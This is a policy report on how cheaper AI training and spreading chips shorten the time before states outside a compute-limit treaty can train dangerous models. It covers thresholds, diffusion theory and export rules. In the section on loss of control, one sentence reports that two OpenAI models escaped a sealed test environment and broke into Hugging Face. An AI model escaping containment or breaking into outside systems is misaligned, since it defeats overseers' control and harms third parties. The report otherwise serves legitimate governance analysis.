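# How cheaper AI training shortens the time before states outside an agreement can build dangerous models

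## Why a small group of states might be enough today, and why that could change

Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit the development of dangerous artificial intelligence. A common design caps the computation anyone may use to train a new AI model. Its supporters think a few states could enforce such a cap, because very few factories make the necessary chips and most of the chips are in very few countries. Governments have not yet agreed to such a limit. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed only to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

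In this report, the coalition is the group of states that join such an agreement, and a non-participant is a state outside the coalition or a developer working in one. Making a model of a given ability takes less computation every year, and chips keep spreading to new owners, so a coalition that is large enough now may not stay large enough.

### What training is, and how to count it

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. To train it, a developer runs data through the model (for a chatbot, mostly text), measures how far the output is from what it should have been, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The computer repeats this over trillions of fragments of text, called tokens. Developers call this long first phase pre-training, and they usually follow it with shorter rounds of further training.

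Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing it with the speed of the computer. The total is in FLOP, floating-point operations, and the speed is in FLOP per second. To get from chips to a total, multiply four things:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved × seconds

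Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a rated speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format most developers use for training. Chips never reach the rated speed in practice, because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, put the usual share between 20 and 60 percent. Take 40 percent. One H100 running for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, then performs

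1 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^21 FLOP.

At 40 percent utilization, a thousand H100s deliver about 10^24 FLOP in a month, and a hundred thousand deliver about 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B provides a real case for checking this rate. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s, using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same utilization, that would take 67 days, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as typical for the largest models.

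### Why agreements limit compute and not capability

Governments care about what a model can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for four new institutions, points out that governments often learn of a capability only after a developer has trained the model, or even released it. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, however, by multiplying six by the planned number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, this estimate is within about 6 percent of a much more detailed calculation.

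*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a state mostly cannot withdraw a model if it learns only after training that the model is dangerous. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and no state can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. If states waited for test results before acting, they would end up having to police small clusters everywhere.

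Compute also has practical advantages. Heim and Koessler note that an outside party, such as the company renting out the chips, can confirm how much a developer used without seeing its secrets, and that the burden falls on the developers with the most money. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify regulators and test the model, but the Act doesn't ban it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a much stricter treaty that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor training above 10^22. A 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars and, by the arithmetic above, needs a thousand H100s for a month.

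Compute is a crude proxy for danger, though. The best evidence for using it comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's error on text it has not seen. That error does not translate directly into any particular ability, and scaling laws assume that algorithms and data stay the same, which they do not. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model needs, and calls its own ceiling a gamble. Erben and colleagues think the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers get more out of later training and out of letting models compute for longer before answering. They would use a threshold to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day, not to track a fixed level of capability over the years. A treaty like MIRI's relies on compute for that second purpose, the one for which Erben and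 colleagues trust it least. The treaty's supporters can fairly reply that nothing better is available before training starts.

### What counts as a dangerous capability

Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it can directly cause catastrophic harm, if it can substantially help to develop another model that does, or if someone could modify it to do either. Here, a dangerous capability is an ability that puts a model in this class.

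People most often cite the worry that a model could guide a novice through biological weapons work that now takes an expert. MIRI notes that AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out substantial help of this sort. Another worry is automated hacking, where a ban on the capability alone is hard to draft because finding flaws is part of both breaking into systems and repairing them.

Automated AI research is less obviously harmful, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers hurts nobody directly. Barnett expects the temptation to build such models to be especially strong for this reason. But they can find ways to train the next model with less compute, while running on far fewer chips than their own training took. They are arguably the worst case for a compute limit, because they would speed up the efficiency gains that make the limit less effective.

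Nothing guarantees that these capabilities arrive at the same amount of compute. "The dangerous level" is shorthand for several levels, all of them uncertain.

### Why a few states could control the largest training runs now

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips but do not make them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that a single company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading ones, primarily in Taiwan. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same dependence. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the fast memory inside the chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the finest circuits.

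Four governments could therefore together keep a register of almost every leading AI chip from the day it left the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends this approach over searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. The register would be much less reliable for chips already sold, some of which smugglers have moved without leaving records.

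The main production line outside this group belongs to Huawei, the Chinese company that US export controls have cut off from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it is short of memory. Four percent of Nvidia's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Running together for a month at the 40 percent utilization assumed above, they would perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The real figure would be well below that, since half of the chips are designed for running models and Huawei's software is less mature, but even a tenth of it is far above MIRI's ceiling. A coalition that left China out therefore probably could not rely on controlling the factories alone.

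The chips are also concentrated once installed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. Much of it is at very large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world total, and the share at large sites could be higher because the database includes only those Epoch AI has located. Such sites are difficult to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes estimating a site's power capacity by measuring its chillers and cooling towers in satellite images.

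Scher and Thiergart think the United States might be enough on its own in the short term, by regulating its own companies, if export controls on chips held and its developers protected their models well enough against theft. Both conditions seemed easier to meet in 2024, when they wrote, than they do now, after two more years of smuggling and Chinese chip production. More commonly, the proposed group centres on the United States and China, each able to check on the other, and includes the chip-making states. Barnett thinks diplomatic and economic pressure, or the threat of force, could handle a small number of states that refused to comply, as long as they did not acquire much hardware.

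### How the same coalition could become too small

According to Barnett, a compute limit works only if advanced models need large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and if any model a developer can train below the limit is harmless. Both conditions can fail even if every state complies with the agreement.

Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP. That would require a hundred thousand H100s running for a month, as many as the largest AI data centre in the world had in mid-2024. If better methods cut the requirement a hundredfold, a thousand chips would be enough. They would draw about a megawatt, as much as a thousand American homes, and would be hard to detect by satellite. Barnett puts published estimates of the rate of improvement at threefold to sixtyfold a year, so a hundredfold cut could take anywhere from four years to little more than one. If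 improvement continued for long enough, a single consumer graphics card would suffice, and limits on compute would no longer work.

Chips matter independently of training methods, and the coalition's percentage share of them is a misleading measure of what other states can do. By Stanford HAI's count, the world's AI computing capacity had reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. If a coalition held 99 percent of that, the remaining 1 percent would equal 171,000 H100s, enough for a training run of nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a month if one owner could gather them or link them efficiently. Non-participants are kept from doing this partly because their chips are scattered among many owners. As total production grows, the same small share contains more chips, and each new generation of chips provides more operations per dollar.

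Together, these trends could make a coalition that is sufficient today insufficient within a few years. Whether that happens depends on how fast each trend moves, how the coalition responds, and which period one measures.

### Lag behind the leader, and time to a dangerous level

When people ask how far behind a country is, they usually mean its capability lag, which is the time between the leader first reaching a capability and that country reaching it. This is different from the time left before the country can build a dangerous model, and one can grow while the other shrinks.

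If the leading developer is three years away from a dangerous capability and a non-participant trails it by two years, the non-participant is five years away. After a year in which both advance at the same pace, the lag is still two years, but the non-participant is now only four years from the dangerous capability.

If the leader in the original example speeds up and arrives after one year instead of three, while the non-participant carries on as before, the lag at that capability grows from two years to four. The non-participant is still five years away, so the wider lead hasn't delayed it.

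An agreement that binds the leader makes the two measures differ even more. If the coalition stops its own training short of the dangerous level, non-participants gradually catch up with its best permitted model and their lag falls to zero. They may still be years from building a dangerous model, and may even take longer than they would have without the agreement, because they have no stronger model to copy from.

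The lag is also easier to know than the time to a dangerous level. Analysts can estimate the lag from existing models by checking when each developer first matched a given result. The time to a dangerous level depends on an unknown amount of compute, so to get a date from the lag, analysts must also guess when the leaders would reach that level.

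## The theory: cheaper training helps followers and leaders at once

When training gets cheaper, a small developer can afford to match last year's best AI model, and the largest developer can build a better one than before for the same money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) turned this observation into a simple theory of who can train what, and when, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They credit the idea to Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), who asked in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* what happens when AI systems need fewer examples to learn a task, and named the two effects that Pilz and colleagues later applied to compute.

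### From money to performance

The theory distinguishes performance from capability. Performance is what a developer can measure directly, such as a model's error on text it has not seen. A capability is a real-world task the model can do, such as solving a coding problem. Performance tends to rise smoothly, while capabilities can appear abruptly. Pilz and colleagues assume that a model gains a given capability once its performance passes a certain level.

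Money becomes performance in two stages. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget of b operations, at a rate set by hardware price-performance, f_h. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, then determines the performance p that the budget yields:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve with time, because newer chips provide more operations per dollar and newer methods get more out of each operation. If f_c stands for the two combined, then for any investment i

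f_c(i) next year > f_c(i) this year.

This inequality means that the same money buys a better model, which is the performance effect. It also implies the access effect, which is that the same performance costs less. If i dollars were just enough to reach a given performance this year, they will be more than enough next year, so a smaller sum will do as long as performance rises continuously with spending. On a graph of performance against investment, the curve has moved up, which is equivalent to moving left. The two effects are therefore a single change, and anyone who can use the new chips and methods gets both.

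Tucker and colleagues also considered what form a gain in efficiency might take. It could act like giving everyone the same amount of extra data, which would most help those with the least, or like multiplying everyone's data by the same factor, which would preserve the ratios between them. The calculations below assume the second form.

### How one capability spreads

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the theory with three spenders: a large investor trying to advance the state of the art, a secondary actor such as a smaller company, and an individual or academic group with very little money. They give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the three budgets are $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000, efficiency rises a hundredfold at each step, and capability Y needs a hundred times as much compute as capability X.

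| Step | Cost of X | Who can train X | Cost of Y | Who can train Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 billion | nobody | $5 trillion | nobody |
| 1 | $500 million | large investor | $50 billion | nobody |
| 2 | $5 million | large investor, secondary actor | $500 million | large investor |
| 3 | $50,000 | all three | $5 million | large investor, secondary actor |

The large investor gets each capability first, and by the time the secondary actor has it, the large investor has a more advanced one. Access to the earlier capability still spreads, even if nobody publishes or leaks anything.

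Pilz and colleagues expect that the largest spenders will usually reach dangerous capabilities first, though they may not notice them at once, and that others will follow as costs fall. They allow for exceptions among specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

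Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread the critical period. Governments could use it to prepare, perhaps with defences built on the leaders' stronger models. Its length follows from the theory. If budgets stay constant and efficiency multiplies all of them equally, then

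capability lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency).

If the leader's budget is a hundred times the follower's, the follower lags by 3.3 years when training efficiency improves fourfold a year, and by two years when it improves tenfold. Faster efficiency gains therefore shorten the critical period even if the budget gap stays the same.

### Testing the assumptions

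Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by assuming that all developers share the same methods, that budgets stay constant, that each developer can use only the models it trains itself, and that compute is a main determinant of what a model can do. Their conclusion that leaders keep their advantage also requires that better performance never stops being useful.

Developers do not share all their methods. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated how much differences between developers matter. They related the scores of 809 language models, released between late 2022 and early 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to each model's training compute, release date and developer. Progress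 shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. The differences between developers were larger. The most efficient developers needed about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers needed for the same score.

Scale makes access even more unequal. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes may account for most of the progress in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. If that is right, efficiency gains measured on the largest models overstate the gains for a small non-participant. Secrecy and scale both slow the access effect, but neither stops it while some useful methods keep spreading.

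The assumption that performance has no ceiling is false for some tasks. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and improvements since then have hardly mattered. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, the performance effect no longer helps it, but the access effect still lets others catch up.

Diminishing returns can do much the same without a hard ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Each year both get 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the large one's 14-fold. The part of a model's error that training can remove falls in proportion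 to C^(−0.155), where C is effective compute. After t years the gap in error between the two is proportional to

3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t).

Both terms shrink towards zero. The gap widens for a little over three years and then narrows, even though the large developer outspends the small one by more every year. With an older estimate of the exponent, the gap peaks after about ten years.

Some of the same researchers later showed that this result depends on using error as the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit. On a measure without one, the gap generally disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. Chess provides examples of both. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra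 compute no longer produces more wins against people. In matches between chess programs, the one with more compute can keep its advantage. Similarly, a model's success rate on one-hour programming tasks cannot exceed 100 percent, but the length of the tasks it can complete has no obvious limit. The paper concludes that, for capabilities with an upper limit, restricting a rival's chips holds the rival back only temporarily.

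Constant budgets are the least realistic assumption. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, though many of these commitments stretch over years. The lag lengthens if the leader's spending grows faster than the follower's. If efficiency and the leader's budget both quadruple every year while the follower's budget stays the same, each year's new capabilities take the follower a year longer to match than the previous year's. As in the earlier example of a leader that speeds up, the follower still reaches each capability no later than it would have otherwise.

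Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute, which rose nearly 5,000-fold between the best model at the start of their period and the best at the end. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32 percent of the variation in scores. Compute seems to determine which developers lead, but to be a much weaker guide to who can match an older result, which is what a state outside the agreement would be trying to do. The data exclude reasoning models, which compute at length before answering, and some of the figures for the largest models are outside estimates.

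The assumption that developers use only their own models fails whenever a leader releases a model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, or someone steals them. The follower then gets the model's capabilities without paying to train it.

### If the leaders stop

Pilz and colleagues do not work out the situation an agreement would create, so what follows is an inference from their model.

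Suppose the coalition's members agree to stop at some level of performance. They give up the performance effect, because they don't build the better model that their money could buy each year. The cost of matching the coalition's best model keeps falling until non-participants, who aren't bound by the limit, can afford it, so they catch up while the coalition stays at the agreed level.

This resembles a natural performance ceiling, except that a treaty limits only its members, so a non-participant that catches up with them can keep advancing.

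Suppose the large investor in the example above belongs to the coalition and stops after step 1, when it has X but not Y. The secondary actor, which is outside the coalition, still gets X at step 2. Without the agreement, the large investor would have gotten Y at step 2. Instead, the secondary actor gets Y at step 3. The agreement has delayed Y by one step, but the first developer to have it is one that the agreement does not bind.

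The delay equals the lag between the most advanced member and the most advanced non-participant, so it depends heavily on who is in second place. *Who Can Say No?* warns that a company pausing alone could lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same fear across the industry. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The warning is about right for one company with close rivals, since the delay would be short, but it is less convincing for a coalition that includes all the front-runners. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the United States might halt first and use the time its lead provides to negotiate a wider halt.

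Pilz and colleagues come close to this reasoning when they discuss a coordinated pause. They think a pause would probably work only while few actors had the capability in question, and that during a long pause more actors would gradually gain that capability through the access effect.

The weak point of the inference is that the theory assumes efficiency improves by itself, whoever is working on it. In practice, followers learn much of what they know from the leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning what the leader has already worked out. When the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so catching up takes longer than the original lag. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, and 81 percent of its progress at the outset comes from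 the leader. The six and twelve months are assumptions taken from a published scenario, and the 81 percent follows from them. The paper therefore gives good reason to expect a delay longer than the lag, but does not measure how much longer.

Non-participants could also make some of the progress themselves. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 methods used in training two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. That count covers only the experiments in the original papers, not failed attempts or later full-scale tests. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish methods that help mainly when compute is plentiful from methods that help at any scale. A ban on large training runs would not prevent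 research on the second kind.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), however, models growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete as proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth would halve growth in task length. If that holds outside the coalition too, non-participants short of chips would advance much more slowly than the simple theory implies. So the access effect would probably continue after a halt, but more slowly than while the leaders were still racing.

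A halt would not necessarily end the coalition's lead permanently. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two ways a developer might resume after a pause. It might continue at its old pace from where it stopped, or jump to where it would have been without the pause. The theory of Pilz and colleagues implies a jump, because members could use the cheaper chips and better methods as soon as they resume. The coalition could therefore respond if a non-participant gets too close, but only by ending the halt.

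It also lets a cheater catch up faster. Gan considers a pause that both leader and follower observe while their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that secretly resumed at the start of the pause would need twelve months to reach the leader's frozen level, but one that resumed two years in would need less than six.

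## Whether danger depends on an absolute level or on distance from the leaders

A non-participant that catches up with the coalition's best model is not necessarily a threat. On the absolute view, a model is dangerous if it can help a novice make a pathogen or can escape its developer's control, even if others have better models. On the relative view, the danger depends on what the defenders have, so a state two years behind the leaders poses much less risk than one that has caught up with them.

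A coalition should track how far non-participants' capabilities lag behind the leaders' if it thinks danger depends on that gap, or how much time is left before a non-participant reaches the dangerous level if it thinks danger depends on absolute capability.

The policy researcher Helen Toner similarly distinguishes two kinds of policy target in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). A frontier target is the most advanced system of the day, which needs an enormous computing cluster. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. Toner thinks the access effect works fast, and that a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip within a couple of years.

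### Which view fits which risk

Biological misuse fits the absolute view best. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that a model could supply protocols and troubleshooting advice that let non-experts produce biological weapons cheaply. Those instructions would work equally well if someone else had a better model. The better model might help find a treatment, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein-prediction model would easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

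Other defences do matter. If every seller of synthetic DNA screened its orders, the same model would be less useful to an attacker. The level at which a model becomes dangerous therefore depends on laboratories, vaccines and regulation, but very little on who has the best AI.

Hacking fits the relative view more closely, because the same ability can be used to find flaws and to fix them. A defender with a stronger model can search its own software first, leaving less for a weaker model to find. But this helps only if someone installs the fixes. Toner counts attacks on critical infrastructure among the fixed capabilities, and worries that its operators may find it extremely difficult to overhaul their security. So an old model may stay dangerous for years to a power company that rarely updates its systems, while posing little threat to a well-maintained browser.

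Military advantage is the clearest case of danger that depends on distance from the leaders. Pilz and colleagues describe zero-sum competition, where all the value comes from outperforming an opponent, so even a slight lead can bring large gains. Their examples are financial trading, litigation and entertainment, but the same reasoning applies to much of warfare. The value of software that directs drones, for example, depends on what the enemy's software can do. The exception is a model that helps a weak state build a weapon of mass destruction, since such a weapon can deter a much stronger enemy.

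The risk of losing control of a model depends mainly on the model's absolute level of capability. Whether it can evade its developer depends on its own abilities and the safeguards around it, and leading the field does not protect the developer. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that in the summer of 2026 two of OpenAI's leading models escaped the sealed system in which the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

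Stronger models might be able to contain a weaker one that escaped control, but only if the leaders already had strong models they could trust. Pilz and colleagues point out that models which are hard to control would also be hard to use for defence. Recognising an uncontrollable model and refusing to deploy it would not be enough either, because falling costs would eventually let someone else build one.

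Being ahead is therefore reassuring to a coalition worried mainly about a military rival, but not very reassuring to one worried mainly about pandemics or loss of control. Even against a rival, the reassurance lasts only while the coalition stays ahead, which is harder if its members have agreed to halt.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for something close to the critical period that Heim and Pilz describe. The buffer begins once people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do with AI, and ends when that capability is widely available. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. They argue that restricting development and diffusion becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows,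 and that such restrictions block beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

Much of this work does not involve AI. For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. For hacking, she suggests training the people who operate infrastructure, planning for recovery, and adding the newest models' abilities to common defensive software before attackers have anything equivalent. She offers these suggestions as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

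The preparation would need to start early. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer for one capability, helping novices make known pathogens, had already begun. Her evidence included OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) gives similar advice, based on an economic model. In the model, an actor seeks a capability when its value to that actor exceeds the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more actors seek the capability than the authorities will allow, and stopping them becomes a larger task even if policy stays the same. Export controls raise the cost again, which mostly affects actors who were only just willing to pay. Sytsma concludes that controls delay the spread of the capability for a limited time, and that the delay is longer if the cost of enforcement rises slowly with the number of actors.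 He recommends using that time to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the models become easy to get.

To illustrate the problem, Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that even the real nuclear regime has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It attributes what success the regime has had to the physical bottleneck of enriched uranium.

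The main objection is that preparation may not work where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military technologies by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that the balance between attack and defence varied widely as investment grew, and that some technologies, such as missiles, probably favoured the attacker. Pilz and colleagues suspect that biotechnology may favour the attacker so strongly that the spread of models in that field would pose an unacceptable risk. In such cases, they think governments may have to restrict the capability itself.

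Defending with better models has further limits. A cyber defence system may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without a human, and protecting people from AI manipulation could mean monitoring private messages. The defender's lead is also smallest against well-resourced states, which can train models much closer to the frontier than individuals can. This is a serious limitation for a coalition, because the non-participants it most needs to worry about are states.

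If the coalition halts before reaching a dangerous capability, its members never build the stronger models that Pilz and colleagues hope to use for defence. The coalition also cannot test the capability before others have it, so it would have to prepare from forecasts and rely more on measures like vaccines and DNA screening.

Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short, because new techniques could suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking, or several threats could arrive within a few years. She also excludes loss of control from her argument, because societies have long experience of dangerous tools in bad hands and none of machines more capable than people. Her case against strict controls therefore concerns misuse and is weaker against a treaty meant to prevent loss of control. Even for misuse, she favours limited delays, such as keeping new frontier models private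 for a time. During such a delay, adaptation can raise the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

Regulators who set thresholds in training compute also have to choose between an absolute and a relative one. An absolute threshold is a fixed number, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. A relative threshold stays a set distance from the largest training run so far, so it rises as training runs get larger.

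Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each kind would cover. They started from a database of notable models and used the 296 from 2017 to 2023 with known training compute. The forecast has three steps:

1. Project the compute used for all AI work, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold.
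2. Assign part of it to training models for release: 40 percent in 2025 and 2026, then 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.
3. Divide that part among models of different sizes in the proportions of past years, when around 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.

They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs. One input was the share of each year's training compute that goes to the largest run, which ranged mostly between 5 and 50 percent.

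In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. By the end of 2028, Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81), both 90 percent intervals. But they expect only 6 to 35 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, and the median stays at 14 to 16 throughout.

These figures exaggerate the difference, because the counts for absolute thresholds are running totals, while the count for the relative threshold covers a single year. Subtracting the 2027 medians from the 2028 medians gives roughly 48 new models above 10^25 and 34 above 10^26 in 2028, compared with 15 near the largest run. The absolute thresholds would still cover two or three times as many new models, and the number they add each year keeps growing, while the yearly number near the largest run does not.

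Kumar and Manning checked their method against data from 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their intervals. This is weak support for the method because they had fitted the model to those same years and some intervals were very wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP by 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128 and the observed count was 54.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) provides better support, with a separate forecast that starts from investment in the largest training run. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24, and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure is very uncertain, with 61 models in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. This forecast and Kumar and Manning's use the same database, which misses many smaller models.

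A relative compute threshold covers a stable number of models, which suits a regulator with limited staff. But Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a relative and an absolute threshold also depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier. If it comes from the absolute amount, a relative threshold stops covering models that are still as dangerous as before.

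A hypothetical example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the largest run today uses 10^27 FLOP, a relative threshold is set at a tenth of that, or 10^26 FLOP, and a model with some dangerous capability takes the same amount to train. Suppose also that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the trend in Epoch AI's median scenario, and that the compute needed for the capability falls threefold a year, the slowest of the published rates that Barnett cites.

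| Years from now | Largest run (FLOP) | Relative threshold | Absolute threshold | Compute needed for the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4.6 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10^28 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 9.7 × 10^28 | 9.7 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After three years, a developer could use about 2,600 times the compute the capability needs and still be under the relative threshold. The absolute threshold would also be too high, but by a factor of only 27. To keep covering the same capability, the absolute threshold would have to fall by a factor of three each year, so a treaty would need a procedure for lowering it.

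A relative threshold makes more sense for finding dangers that nobody has identified yet. The newest models are the most likely to have unfamiliar abilities, while regulators have had time to learn what older ones can do. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, recommended audits especially for closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) that surpass the best open-weight models. It considered closed models a good indicator of what open ones would later be able to do. Such audits could show governments what to prepare for during an adaptation buffer, but they would not justify dropping controls on an older model already known to be dangerous.

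### The US rule that followed the best open-weight model

The United States briefly had a rule with a moving threshold, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It took effect on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. The Trump administration withdrew it earlier that month.

The Framework restricted the export of model parameters as well as chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that the United States had not restricted parameter exports before. A company needed a licence to export a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials would apply a presumption of refusal for most destinations. Open-weight models were exempt, which Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer*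 (2025) attributes to the government's view of their risks and benefits at the time.

A second exemption made the threshold move. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the rule did not cover a closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one, and it measured power by the number of training operations. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) confirms that this applied even above 10^26. In effect,

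control threshold = the larger of 10^26 FLOP and the training compute of the largest open-weight model.

At first the fixed number applied. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models at the time, was trained with only 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Bureau of Industry and Security believed that no existing model, open or closed, met the criteria for control. If a developer had later published the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, closed models trained with less than that would no longer have been subject to export controls. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as letting the scale "float upwards".

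Kumar and Manning's relative threshold follows the leader, whereas the Bureau's followed the models anyone could download. If open-weight developers had stopped publishing larger models, the Bureau's threshold would have stayed the same, and more closed models would have crossed it as the leaders advanced. That is reasonable for an export control, because refusing a rival a closed model achieves little when the rival can download a better one. But the downloadable model may itself be dangerous. The Bureau justified the rule partly by the risk that AI would help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and the exemption lifted control over that risk just as the capability became available to everyone.

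Comparing models by compute caused errors in both directions. If an efficiently trained open-weight model matched a closed model that had used several times as much compute, the closed model would have stayed under control needlessly. A large but poorly trained open-weight model would have led to controls being lifted from much more capable closed models.

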